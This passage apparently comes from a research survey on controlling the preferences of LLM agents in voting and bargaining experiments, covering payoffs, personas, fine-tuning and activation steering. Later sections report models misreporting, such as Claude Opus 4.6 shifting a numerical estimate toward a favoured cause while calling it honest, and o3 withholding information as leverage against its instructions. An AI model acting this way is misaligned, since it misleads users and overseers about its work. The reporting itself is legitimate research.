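The first group mainly wants roads, the second wants only clinics, and the third wants the town to spend more on both. An agent can now value an amendment that moves $2 million of B's clinic money to roads. The amendment gives the three kinds of voter 90, 40 and 92 points, a total of 534, which is slightly better than B's 530. The efficiency benchmark therefore becomes the best budget that the rules allow, which the researcher has to find. The agent also has to do arithmetic, and a mistake would look like a different preference. Code can prevent this by calculating the agent's payoff from each proposal and showing it to the agent.

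A persona for one of the first three voters might read: "You drive a delivery van, and bad roads slow you down and cost you money. You would like a clinic nearby but rarely need one." Most readers would guess that this person ranks A over B over C. But the description fits someone who values B at either 20 or 70. The difference doesn't affect a sincere plurality vote, but it could change the result of bargaining, or of a rule under which voters score each policy. Efficiency also can't be calculated without numbers. And the model may fill in the driver's age, income and politics from its training text, perhaps differently for a union ballot than for a town meeting.

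### Utility functions for workers who vote

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, combined formulas with personas in a simulated economy of up to 100 workers, all run on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker chose how many hours to work. Another agent, the planner, set the tax rates, and the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares. In the simpler version, a worker's utility was

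$$u(c, t) = \frac{c^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - \psi\, t^{\delta}$$

where $c$ is income after taxes and the rebate, and $t$ is hours worked. The parameter $\eta$ determines how quickly extra income loses its value, while $\psi$ and $\delta$ determine how unpleasant extra hours are. Workers did not have to solve the formula. The simulation told them in words whether their last change in hours had raised or lowered their utility, and they adjusted.

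The second version added personas, such as a 32-year-old startup founder to whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success." The model judged whether a worker with that persona would be satisfied, and recorded the verdict as $s = 1$ or $s = 0$. Dissatisfied workers lost a fixed amount $\phi$:

$$u_{\text{bounded}}(c, t) = u(c, t) - (1 - s)\,\phi$$

In one example, a simulated founder earning about $180,000 reported being satisfied because it kept 68 cents of its next dollar, above its target of 65. The penalty for dissatisfaction was large enough that a tax schedule one bracket away from the persona's preference would halve the worker's utility. A good part of the payoff therefore depended on a yes-or-no answer from the same model whose preferences the researchers were trying to set.

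At the end of each tax year, the workers read the candidates' written platforms and elected the next planner, who would set taxes. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other. Their utility stayed at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 percent lower. Karten and colleagues call this majority exploitation, and it can be seen in the utility scores without relying on anyone's complaints. But this society used the version with verdicts, so the gap may reflect dissatisfaction as well as lower income. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and total welfare rose or fell with the quality of the winner's policy.

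The verdicts would be a bigger problem when comparing elected and appointed planners. A worker who voted for the winner might judge the same tax rates more kindly, so the election would appear to raise welfare even if nobody's income or hours had changed. A researcher could avoid this by scoring both arrangements with the first formula and reporting satisfaction separately.

### Values and concrete preferences

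A prompt can name a general value instead of describing a whole person. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. A typical prompt begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", then defines power as status and control over people and resources. In Schwartz's theory, the values form a circle, and people who care a lot about one value tend to care less about those opposite it. The researchers gave seven models a standard values questionnaire, worked out which values rose and fell together, and compared the resulting map with the human one. Agreement was about 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

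This figure shows that a population of agents with different value prompts varied in roughly the way people do, but it doesn't measure how hard any one agent would hold out for policy A. The questionnaire also covers much of what the prompt has just stated. Questions about behavior, such as giving to charity, were a harder test, and on those the correlation between the models' pattern and the human pattern averaged 0.59.

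A researcher simulating a human population also has to choose the mix of prompts. According to the human research that Yehudai and colleagues used, up to 53 percent of people have no single dominant value. When they gave that share of their simulated population no value prompt, average agreement with the human map was 0.83, compared with 0.79 when each of the ten values had an equal share.

A prompt that names one value can change several others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) induced 15 values, including honesty and creativity, in eight open models through prompts, training, or both. The training rewarded the model for favoring whichever of two responses expressed the value. In the instruction-tuned OLMo 2, the intended value appeared in about 3 percent of responses with no intervention, 54 percent with a prompt alone, 4 percent with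 training alone and 56 percent with both. The prompt had no effect on models without any post-training, and training mattered more for them.

Inducing a value also induced related ones, such as innovation with creativity and fairness with justice. When Arora and colleagues combined prompts with training, all 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and validating. Inducing honesty or empathy made models refuse more harmful requests. Inducing creativity made them refuse fewer, and the drop was larger than when deception or violence was induced. More validating agents might reach agreement sooner in a committee whatever their payoffs, so a researcher comparing two committees with different values could mistake an effect of tone for an effect of the values.

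An abstract value also leaves the agent to decide what counts as acting on it. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo et al., 2026) tested four web agents on copies of shopping and travel sites, with tasks such as buying milk or booking a flight. Each prompt included an abstract value such as tradition, a concrete preference such as vegan food, or neither. Across 427 completed runs, agents given a value usually began by working out what it might mean. One agent took tradition as a reason to look for family-owned cafés. Agents given a concrete preference usually went straight to the matching filter or search term.

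Some agents cited the value in their prompt but acted on another cue. They clicked on discounts while citing universalism, Schwartz's term for concern for all people and for nature, or justified buying organic milk as innovative. Discount and "best seller" badges strongly influenced the agents. With a value prompt, GPT-4o completed tasks in an average of 2.6 steps when the pages had badges and 5.9 when they did not. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for the type of task. Agents with no value or preference in their prompts already leaned toward frugality and conformity, the same tendencies these badges appeal to.

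An institution that shows a running vote count puts something like a "best seller" badge on the leading policy. Agents with abstract values may follow it and explain afterward how the leading policy serves their value, while the same agents would have to work out an answer for themselves under a secret ballot. The researcher would then be comparing two interpretations of the value as well as two institutions. A concrete preference leaves less room for this. (Whether a persona or value lasts through a long run is a separate question.)

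### Training on solved games

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to follow a formula after finding that stated payoffs had little effect. Their main game was a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees that choice before making its own. Each player gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$, where $T > R > P > S$.

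Untrained GPT-4o cooperated 97 percent of the time as the first player, and 98 percent of the time as the second player if the first had cooperated, compared with 30 and 31 percent for human subjects. Across six sets of payoffs, the human rate for the first player ranged from 18 to 43 percent, while GPT-4o's stayed between 94 and 100 percent. Raising the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 made no difference, and describing the agent as self-interested had little effect. The prompt included the payoffs throughout, so a model can be given a payoff table and still act on its default tendencies.

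Lu and colleagues then defined two kinds of agent. The self-interested agent maximizes its expected payoff:

$$u_{\text{self}}(x, \hat{y}) = \sum_{\zeta} \eta(x, \hat{y}, \zeta)\, \pi(\zeta)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's strategy and $\hat{y}$ is what it expects the other player to do. Each $\zeta$ is a possible sequence of moves, $\eta$ is the probability of that sequence and $\pi$ is the agent's payoff from it. The moral agent also considers what it would get if the other player used the same strategy:

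$$u_{\text{moral}}(x, \hat{y}) = (1-\kappa)\sum_{\zeta} \eta(x, \hat{y}, \zeta)\, \pi(\zeta) + \kappa \sum_{\zeta} \eta(x, x, \zeta)\, \pi(\zeta)$$

The weight $\kappa$ was 0.5, so the two considerations counted equally. This is a version of Kant's question about what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

For each kind of agent, the researchers generated 400 examples with different payoffs, computed the best strategy and wrote out the reasoning. In one example, $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$ are 90, 81, 38 and 34. A self-interested second player defects either way, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. The first player expects the other to return cooperation 28 percent of the time, so cooperating is worth $0.28 \times 81 + 0.72 \times 34 = 47.16$. Eleven percent of second players cooperate even after a defection, so defecting is worth $0.11 \times 90 + 0.89 \times 38 = 43.72$.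 The self-interested agent should therefore cooperate when it moves first and defect when it moves second.

Under the moral formula, the same payoffs lead to a different choice. The agent is equally likely to play either role. If it returns cooperation, its expected payoff is about 49.7 against the assumed opponent and 81 against a copy of itself, for an average of 65.3. If it defects after the other player cooperates, the figures are 51.2 and 62, for an average of 56.6. The moral agent therefore returns cooperation, even though this lowers its expected payoff against the assumed opponent by about 1.5.

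Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on these examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which adjusts a copy of the model without giving the customer its weights. The training greatly changed the model's behavior. As second player, the self-interested agent never cooperated, while the moral agent cooperated 89 percent of the time after the first player cooperated and 6 percent after the first player defected. But the self-interested agent always cooperated as first player, even when its stated expectations made defection the better choice. The researchers suspect that the training set contained too many cases in which cooperating first was correct.

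They estimated $\kappa$ from the trained agents' choices. The estimate for the moral agent was 0.41, against a target of 0.5. The estimate for the self-interested agent was 0.17, against a target of zero, which is further off than the 0.05 estimated for untrained GPT-4o. They note that $\kappa$ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave as it does, so these figures may partly reflect the estimation method.

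The self-interested agent did worse in games outside its training. In a trust game, it returned money 55 percent of the time, although keeping the money always paid more. In an ultimatum game, it rejected every offer that would have given it 15 points, although rejection left it with 10. If one institution resembles the training game and another does not, agents may therefore follow their assigned preference under the first and something else under the second. Training did make the agents less dependent on wording in a pricing simulation. The untrained model had the largest gap between prices under prompts that hinted at collusion and prices under prompts that stressed competition.

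Some models may need no such training. Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, both released in 2025, almost never cooperated in these games, though they did accept ultimatum offers. A researcher who wants self-interested agents might do better to test several models first.

### Steering internal activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works on. In activation steering, the researcher adds something to these numbers while the model runs:

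$$h' = h + \lambda w$$

Here $h$ is the original list, $w$ is a direction associated with some trait, and $\lambda$ is the strength. The prompt and the trained model stay the same.

The hard part is finding $w$. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods, both tried on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. In the first, the researchers recorded the model's activations while it made many choices, then fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those activations whether the model would choose the risky option. The probe's weights give the direction. The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The nonzero entries, called features, tend to correspond to recognizable concepts, and the researcher increases those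 related to risk.

Fan and colleagues had agents choose between 50 tokens for certain and a 50 percent chance of winning $n$ tokens. The options are worth the same on average when $n$ is 100. Unmodified agents switched to the gamble at about 125 tokens, which is mildly cautious. With a risk-taking persona they switched at about 20, and with feature steering at just over 50. Small changes in wording had erratic effects. "Barely risky" did nothing, while "slightly risky" moved the switching point to between 20 and 25. Weaker feature steering gave intermediate values, such as 75. With the probe, the researchers could place the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200, with an average error of about 2 tokens.

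An agent that switches at 20 gives up a certain 50 tokens for a coin flip that pays at most 20. No taste for risk, however strong, would justify this if the agent preferred more tokens to fewer. The persona seems to have made the agent choose whatever looked risky, regardless of the payoff. The lowest probe settings have the same problem, so a researcher using this lottery should keep the switching point above 50.

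Prompts can adjust some preferences by degrees, but longer prompts did not solve the problem for risk. When Fan and colleagues included worked examples, the switching point stayed between 97 and 101 whatever share of them showed a choice to gamble. In the ultimatum game, however, changing the mix of examples moved the lowest offer agents would accept from about 10 tokens to about 40.

The probe may also have partly learned to detect large prizes, because the unmodified model gambled only when the prize was large. Adding the probe's direction would still move the switching point, but it might not make an agent bolder in a negotiation. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, offer some evidence that a steered risk preference can carry over to other tasks. They had the smaller model Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between gambles, used these to estimate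 its preference for each kind of gamble, and looked for activations that predicted the estimates. The resulting direction made the model bolder or more cautious with a new set of gambles and changed how risky it rated real-world acts. A direction based only on the contrast between words for risk and words for safety had little effect on choices.

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, argue that steering adjusts an agent more smoothly than prompts do. They asked Gemma 2 9B to choose between a stock fund and government bonds. As they turned up a feature for risk aversion, the probability of choosing bonds rose gradually. When they instead told the model to be 10, 20 or 30 percent more risk-averse, the probability moved in jumps. The much larger GPT-5.5 also responded in jumps, even when the prompts used finer increments. The jumps are perhaps unsurprising,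 since "20 percent more risk-averse" has no agreed meaning. A fairer test would compare steering with a prompt that specifies how many points to deduct for a given amount of risk.

Chen and colleagues also found that the prompts changed the activity of other financial concepts, in one case by about half as much as they changed risk aversion. But they measured these side effects with the same set of features they used for steering, and turning up one feature leaves the others at that layer unchanged almost by construction. Their test of behavior is more convincing. The model chose between two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Risk aversion gives no reason to choose the $7 million project, but the model chose it when prompted to be risk-averse enough. With steering, it chose the $12 million project at every strength they tried.

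Steering requires access to the model's activations, which rules out models available only through a company's ordinary interface. Fan and colleagues warn that steering too hard produces nonsense, and that turning up one feature can activate others. They tested steering only on individual agents, not groups. Steering adjusts general traits such as caution or generosity, so there is no obvious way to use it to make policy B worth exactly 70 points to one voter.

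### Matching the method to the comparison

| Method | What it sets | What can go wrong | Access needed | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | A number for each listed outcome | Default leanings override it | Any model | Voting rules with fixed options, simple markets |
| Formula | A number for every possible outcome | Arithmetic errors | Any model | Budgets, amendments, bargaining |
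| Persona or value | A general direction | Changes in tone and related values, varying interpretations | Any model | Exploring how a varied public might respond |
| Fine-tuning | A type of goal, such as self-interest | Different behavior outside the training games | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Many runs with the same type of agent |
| Steering | The strength of one trait | Effects on other traits, nonsense at high strength | Internal activations | Varying risk attitudes while payoffs stay fixed |

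For the seven voters, the researcher should start with the payoff table, because the options are fixed and efficiency depends on the numbers. If the researcher then lets one group propose amendments, both groups should get the formula, so that only the rules differ between them.

Personas can make the exercise more realistic, but they can also contradict the payoffs. An agent playing a van driver who complains about bad roads but earns 100 points from clinics has two conflicting preferences, and the rules may affect which one it follows. It is safer to write personas that agree with the payoffs, and to run the same comparison without personas to see whether the result changes.

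Fine-tuning makes most sense when the researcher can train agents on a similar number of examples from each institution being compared. Steering is more useful as a second step, after the payoffs are set. With an open model, the researcher could keep the seven-voter table, steer every agent's switching point in the lottery to 75, then 100, then 125, and check whether the same voting rule performs best each time.

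## Making the assigned payoffs outweigh the model's own leanings

An agent may not act on the payoffs it is assigned. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o had the payoffs in its prompt but cooperated almost every time, whatever they were. Smith dealt with the same problem in people by making payment depend on their decisions (salience) and making it large enough to outweigh their other concerns (dominance). Both conditions assume a payment, which a language-model agent doesn't receive, so a researcher has to decide what the conditions mean for such an agent before checking whether it meets them.

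### Whether points can induce anything

A skeptic could argue that a payoff schedule induces no preferences unless someone really pays. Smith's subjects took money home, but an agent that earns 100 points gets nothing it can use, so it arguably has no reason to prefer 100 points to 70. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. The study gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Models offered $0.50 for each correct answer got 68.6 percent right, and models offered nothing got 68.1 percent. The paper argues that a language model has no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computation.

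But every version of their prompt already asked the model to be as accurate as possible, so the bonus gave it no new reason to act differently. The claim about effort is also too strong, since a plain exhortation improved the models' writing in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

Points do seem enough to direct a choice when nothing opposes them. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine models to maximize their points by picking a number from 1 to 3, with the number picked being the points earned. All nine picked 3 in all 50 runs. Smith's derivation required only nonsatiation, which an agent satisfies if it reliably takes more points over fewer, however much it values them.

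The definition at the other extreme, that a schedule has induced a preference whenever the agent's choices follow it, has the advantage of being observable but is too easy to satisfy. Two of the seven voters in the earlier example get the most from policy B, which is also the obvious compromise. An agent that likes compromises would vote for B with or without the payoff table, so its votes would match the schedule even though the schedule had no influence on them. The researcher could find this out by giving the same agent the payoffs of a voter who gains most from A and checking whether its vote changes.

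A workable standard for controlling an agent's preferences is therefore that its choices change to match the payoff schedule, even when its default leanings favor a different choice. Salience and dominance can then be defined without requiring the agent to feel anything about points. Salience means that the prompt states how decisions lead to payoffs, that the agent can work this out correctly, and that its choices respond. Dominance means that the payoffs outweigh the agent's leanings in every choice the institution can present.

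Making payoffs salient can fail even when the model has no leaning against them. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese for very small stakes, apparently misread the numbers and maximized penalties it was supposed to minimize. Giving the payoffs more weight would only have made this agent's choices worse.

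### Measuring a leaning in points

A simple formula makes dominance more precise. It is only an illustration and makes no claim about what happens inside a model. Suppose an agent values outcome $x$ at

$$V(x) = a\,v(x) + d(x)$$

where $v(x)$ is the assigned payoff, $a$ is the weight the agent gives to each point, and $d(x)$ is its default leaning toward $x$. The agent chooses $x$ over $y$ when

$$a\,[v(x) - v(y)] > d(y) - d(x)$$

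The payoffs dominate if this holds for the better-paid option in every relevant choice.

Three of the voters get 100 points from A, 70 from B and nothing from C. If $a$ is 0.1 and these agents lean toward B, as a compromise, with a strength of 4.5, A's advantage of 30 points contributes only 3, which is less than 4.5, so they vote for B. The two voters who like C best gain only 40 points by choosing it over B, so the same leaning makes them vote for B too. B then wins the plurality vote unanimously, and efficiency is 100 percent instead of the 57 percent predicted for sincere voters. A researcher would conclude that plurality rule works as well as pairwise majority for this group, even though the agents' leaning had overridden their payoffs.

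To measure the leaning, the researcher can keep B at 70 points and raise what A pays until the agent switches. This agent switches at 115, so its leaning is worth 45 points. Models sample their answers, so a real agent will switch gradually. If its choices follow a standard logistic curve, then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,[v(A) - v(B)] - 4.5)}}$$

which gives these probabilities:

| Points for A | Advantage over B | Probability of choosing A |
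|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 18% |
| 115 | 45 | 50% |
| 130 | 60 | 82% |
| 145 | 75 | 95% |
| 160 | 90 | 99% |

At the switching point, the payoffs only balance the leaning. Even if each of three such voters chooses A 82 percent of the time, all three choose it only 55 percent of the time, so the researcher needs a larger payoff gap. Larger rewards cost Smith money, but points are free. Tripling every payoff in the seven-voter table raises the smallest gap between any voter's best and second-best policy from 30 to 90, and leaves efficiency unchanged because efficiency is a ratio. This works only if $a$ and $d$ stay the same as the payoffs grow.

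Keeling and colleagues used a similar method in research on whether language models might be sentient. They repeated their number game but told the models that picking 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain, and they raised the stated intensity of the pain from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the third point when the pain was mild and gave it up once the pain passed a threshold. The researchers used a logistic curve to estimate each model's threshold, which they defined as the intensity at which it would take the third point half the time.

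Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 gave up the point at every intensity. Only one point was at stake, so it isn't clear whether a thousand points would have changed their choices. But some leanings may persist however many points are offered, in which case the researcher would have to change the options or use another model.

A measured leaning may also depend heavily on the prompt. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept, on a user's behalf, in return for an inconvenience. Switching the prompt from English to another language raised the amount in all but two cases, by up to a factor of 100. The researcher should therefore measure the leaning under each institution's own prompt.

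A leaning measured with two-option questions may be a poor guide to how an agent will bargain in free text. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. The same approach can measure the strength of a particular leaning. For example, they offered models $1,000 now or various sums later, and found the later sum at which each model was indifferent. But when they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60 percent of the time.

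### Offering a model what it already prefers

Rewarding a model with outcomes it already likes is an alternative to assigning it preferences, but this approach failed for Zhou and Ackerman in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different numbers of people from different countries. The choices were coherent enough that rankings fitted to them predicted 94.4 percent of a separate set of choices.

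Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other models compared the entries without knowing what was at stake. Entries written for an outcome from the top third of a model's ranking beat entries written for one from the bottom third 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). Larger differences in utility did not raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Entries written under direct instructions to make an effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons, and these instructions clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

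This result supports the skeptic less than it first appears to, because the experiment tested whether outcomes a model prefers can motivate it to work. In an experiment with assigned payoffs, the researcher instead tells the agent what to pursue and observes which option it picks. The effort instructions worked, which suggests that telling a model what to do is the more promising approach.

The same results give more reason to worry about default leanings. The models' preferences had no detectable effect on how well they wrote, but they predicted choices between two outcomes very well, and voting involves such choices. On public policy, six of the seven models placed a broader death penalty among their three least preferred policies, and five placed a larger child tax credit among their top three. An agent whose assigned payoffs favor a broader death penalty would have to overcome a strong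 leaning against it. Fiorina and Plott's unlabeled blackboard avoids this problem, but the researcher then can't learn what they hoped to about that policy.

A model's values can also affect its work when it has been instructed not to let them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, as accurately as possible. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause. In one run, the money would go to the good cause only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was 40 million or lower. In the summary of its reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 48, then 41, and finally 36 million, and was repeatedly described as honest.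 Qwen models often stated openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

An agent could presumably override its assigned payoffs in the same way while claiming to maximize them. Its explanations are therefore weak evidence that the payoffs dominate, and the researcher has to compare its choices across prompts that differ only in which option the leaning favors. In an exploratory test, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient, so Zhou and Ackerman's null result may not hold for every kind of task.

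### When the agent's own payoff is flat

If two options have the same payoff for an agent, even a tiny leaning determines which one it picks. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated higher in a separate conversation. In governance experiments, an agent's options are tied whenever its action affects only other agents' payoffs.

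In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a simulated company around this situation. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could ask for a piece, send one or submit a finished task. Sending was free, and the sender kept a copy. Each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted but had instructions in its prompt to maximize the revenue of the whole system. A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted set the ceiling, at an average of 204 completed tasks.

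Low output could mean that agents were unwilling to help or that they were bad at the job. To separate the two, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requested every missing piece, so the agents mainly had to decide whether to send it. In another, software answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit. In two further conditions, they added a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, which was 10 percent of the revenue from a task, or a three-line protocol telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit at once. As percentages of the ceiling, the results were:

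| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Replies automated | Sharing bonus | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 61.7 | 68.5 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 60.3 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 67.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 33.4 | 36.8 |
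| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 49.0 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 |

All eight models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the contrasts between columns are still useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it. OpenAI's o3 did almost everything right when software answered the requests, but got almost nothing done when its copies had to answer each other. Its private notes help explain why. In 39.3 percent of them, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip." The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language. In terms of the formula, o3 seems to have had a leaning toward bargaining that outweighed the instruction to maximize the group's revenue.

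The researchers draw the same conclusion about o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, but the evidence there is weaker. Both did much worse with automated requests than without them, which unwillingness alone wouldn't explain. They also submitted a smaller share of the tasks they were able to finish, with o3-mini's share falling from 95 to 61 percent. The number of automated requests may just have distracted them. Only 0.1 percent of o3-mini's notes mentioned withholding or leverage.

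The sharing bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Nobody paid the $1,000, so this is direct evidence that a payoff schedule can work without real money behind it. The bonus made no clear difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 4.7 percent, well within the variation between runs.

This bonus resembles the 5-cent commission that Smith paid on each trade. Each is a small payment for an action that the main schedule barely rewards, meant to keep a minor competing concern from determining the choice. Smith's commission made up for the trouble of trading, but sending information caused o3 no trouble, so the bonus had to overcome something else. A researcher could measure how strong that was by trying bonuses of $10, $100 and $1,000 in turn.

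Both payments also change the schedule slightly. Agents with the bonus earned money for sending information whether or not it was useful, and some sent pieces that nobody had requested. In a comparison of institutions, a bonus for each message would pay more under a rule that allows ten rounds of discussion than under a silent vote. The researcher should therefore attach the bonus to an action that occurs equally often under every rule, or at least report efficiency without it.

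### Raising the stakes

If a model's own leaning competes with the assigned payoffs, scaling up all the payoffs should weaken the leaning's influence. Huynh and colleagues tried scaling the payoffs in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, setting them at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their original values. GPT-4o became more selfish as the stakes fell, Mistral Large became more selfish as they rose, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern.

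The formula doesn't easily explain GPT-4o's behavior. Low stakes should bring out a model's default leaning, and in Lu and colleagues' games GPT-4o's leaning was strongly cooperative. GPT-4o may treat large numbers as a sign that the situation is serious, which changes the leaning itself. Higher stakes made no difference in those games. So a researcher can't assume that tripling the payoffs will help, and should check the effect for each model.

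The experiment also shows how easily a payoff schedule can be ambiguous. Huynh and colleagues describe their numbers as payoffs and call Option A defection. But depending on the other player's choice, Option A brings 6 or 0, while Option B brings 10 or 2, so a player who wanted high numbers would always choose B. Option A is the selfish choice only if the numbers are penalties, which is how the researchers score the results.

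Their second game, with three players, changed the price of following a leaning instead of the overall stakes. Each agent could contribute 10 to a common pool or keep it. The pool grew by a factor of $r$ and the agents shared it equally, so a contributor's own net return was

$$\frac{10r}{3} - 10$$

A contribution therefore cost the contributor 6.33 when $r$ was 1.1, 3.33 when it was 2, and only 0.33 when it was 2.9. Contributions rose with $r$ for all three models, as one would expect if the agents had a leaning toward cooperation and followed it more often when it was cheap. (A higher $r$ also makes it more profitable to keep the others contributing over ten rounds, so the leaning may not be the whole explanation.)

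The prompt instructed every agent to maximize its personal payoff, but it also described some agents as selfish and others as cooperative. The selfish agents contributed at most 2 percent of the time. The cooperative ones contributed considerably more often despite having the same payoffs and stated goal, so a single adjective apparently outweighed the payoff formula.

### Greedy agents that settle for less

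A model's own leaning can also weaken an assigned preference without reversing it. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 ultimatum games with six models. Two agents, each prompted to be greedy, fair or selfless, had up to five rounds to agree on how to split $10. Before each offer, the proposer picked a label for its strategy, such as "proposing greedily."

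According to the researchers' October 2026 correction, the labels nearly always matched the assigned beliefs. Greedy proposers picked a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games. But they ended up with 60 to 64 percent of the money on average, less than the 70 percent or more that the researchers expected them to claim. Selfless proposers were supposed to keep no more than 30 percent, but they kept more. The researchers suspect that post-training for cooperative behavior makes both kinds of agent less extreme, though they did not test models without such training.

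The shortfall is hard to interpret. The 70 percent figure was an expectation for opening offers, and a greedy agent might sensibly accept less later, since both players get nothing if they never agree. Later concessions don't fully explain the shortfall, because greedy agents' opening offers also missed their target by more than fair agents' did. But "greedy" has no exact value, so an agent that keeps 62 percent has not clearly disobeyed. With a schedule that awarded one point for each dollar kept, the researchers could have calculated the best offer against a given responder and measured the shortfall in points.

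This experiment also suggests that dominance is harder to achieve in bargaining than in voting. A voter chooses among a few policies whose payoffs may be far apart, so a weak leaning has no effect. A bargainer chooses among offers that differ by a few cents, and even a weak leaning can move it from one to the next. As another illustration, suppose an agent keeps $s$ dollars out of 10, dislikes uneven splits, and has no reason to fear rejection. It maximizes

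$$a s - k(s - 5)^2$$

and the best choice is

$$s = 5 + \frac{a}{2k}$$

up to the full $10. With $a = 1$ and $k = 0.4$, the agent keeps $6.25. Raising $a$ to 1.6 brings it to $7, and only at $a = 4$ does it keep everything. The same agent would vote for a policy that paid it $10 over one that paid it $5 even at $a = 2.1$, since the extra money would add 10.5 and the uneven split would subtract 10. A researcher who compared a vote with a negotiation could then find that negotiation leads to fairer outcomes, when the agents' dislike of uneven splits had simply affected one and not the other.

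### Getting the payoffs to bind, and what it costs

The easiest remedies change the payoff schedule or the setting. The researcher can widen the gaps between payoffs, break ties with a small bonus, or replace a controversial policy with a neutral label. Yadav, Black and Sourbut tried removing cues that might encourage rivalry, including a board that showed each agent's revenue. Output more than doubled for GPT-4.1 mini but fell by 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been using the same information to coordinate. The researcher can also choose a model with weaker leanings or fine-tune one toward the payoffs.

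It takes little extra effort to state the goal directly in the prompt, as in "Choose whatever gives you the most points. Fairness to the other participants does not matter unless it affects your points." The agent still has to work out how to get the points. However, such an instruction doesn't always override the model's own leanings. When Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that supposedly came from different models, the agents favored some models over others. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

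With an explicit decision rule, the researcher goes further and tells the agent what to do. The three-line protocol in Yadav, Black and Sourbut's experiment roughly doubled GPT-5 mini's output. But the protocol also described the program that set the ceiling, so agents given it mainly showed how well they could carry out a plan the researchers had already worked out. A researcher can't learn whether a company's rules lead agents to share information if the agents have been ordered to share it.

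For the seven voters, the corresponding rule is "Vote for the policy that gives you the most points." The agents would probably follow it very reliably, but plurality rule would then only reproduce the sincere benchmark the researcher had already calculated. The agents could never vote strategically, even though strategic voting is one of the main ways voting rules differ.

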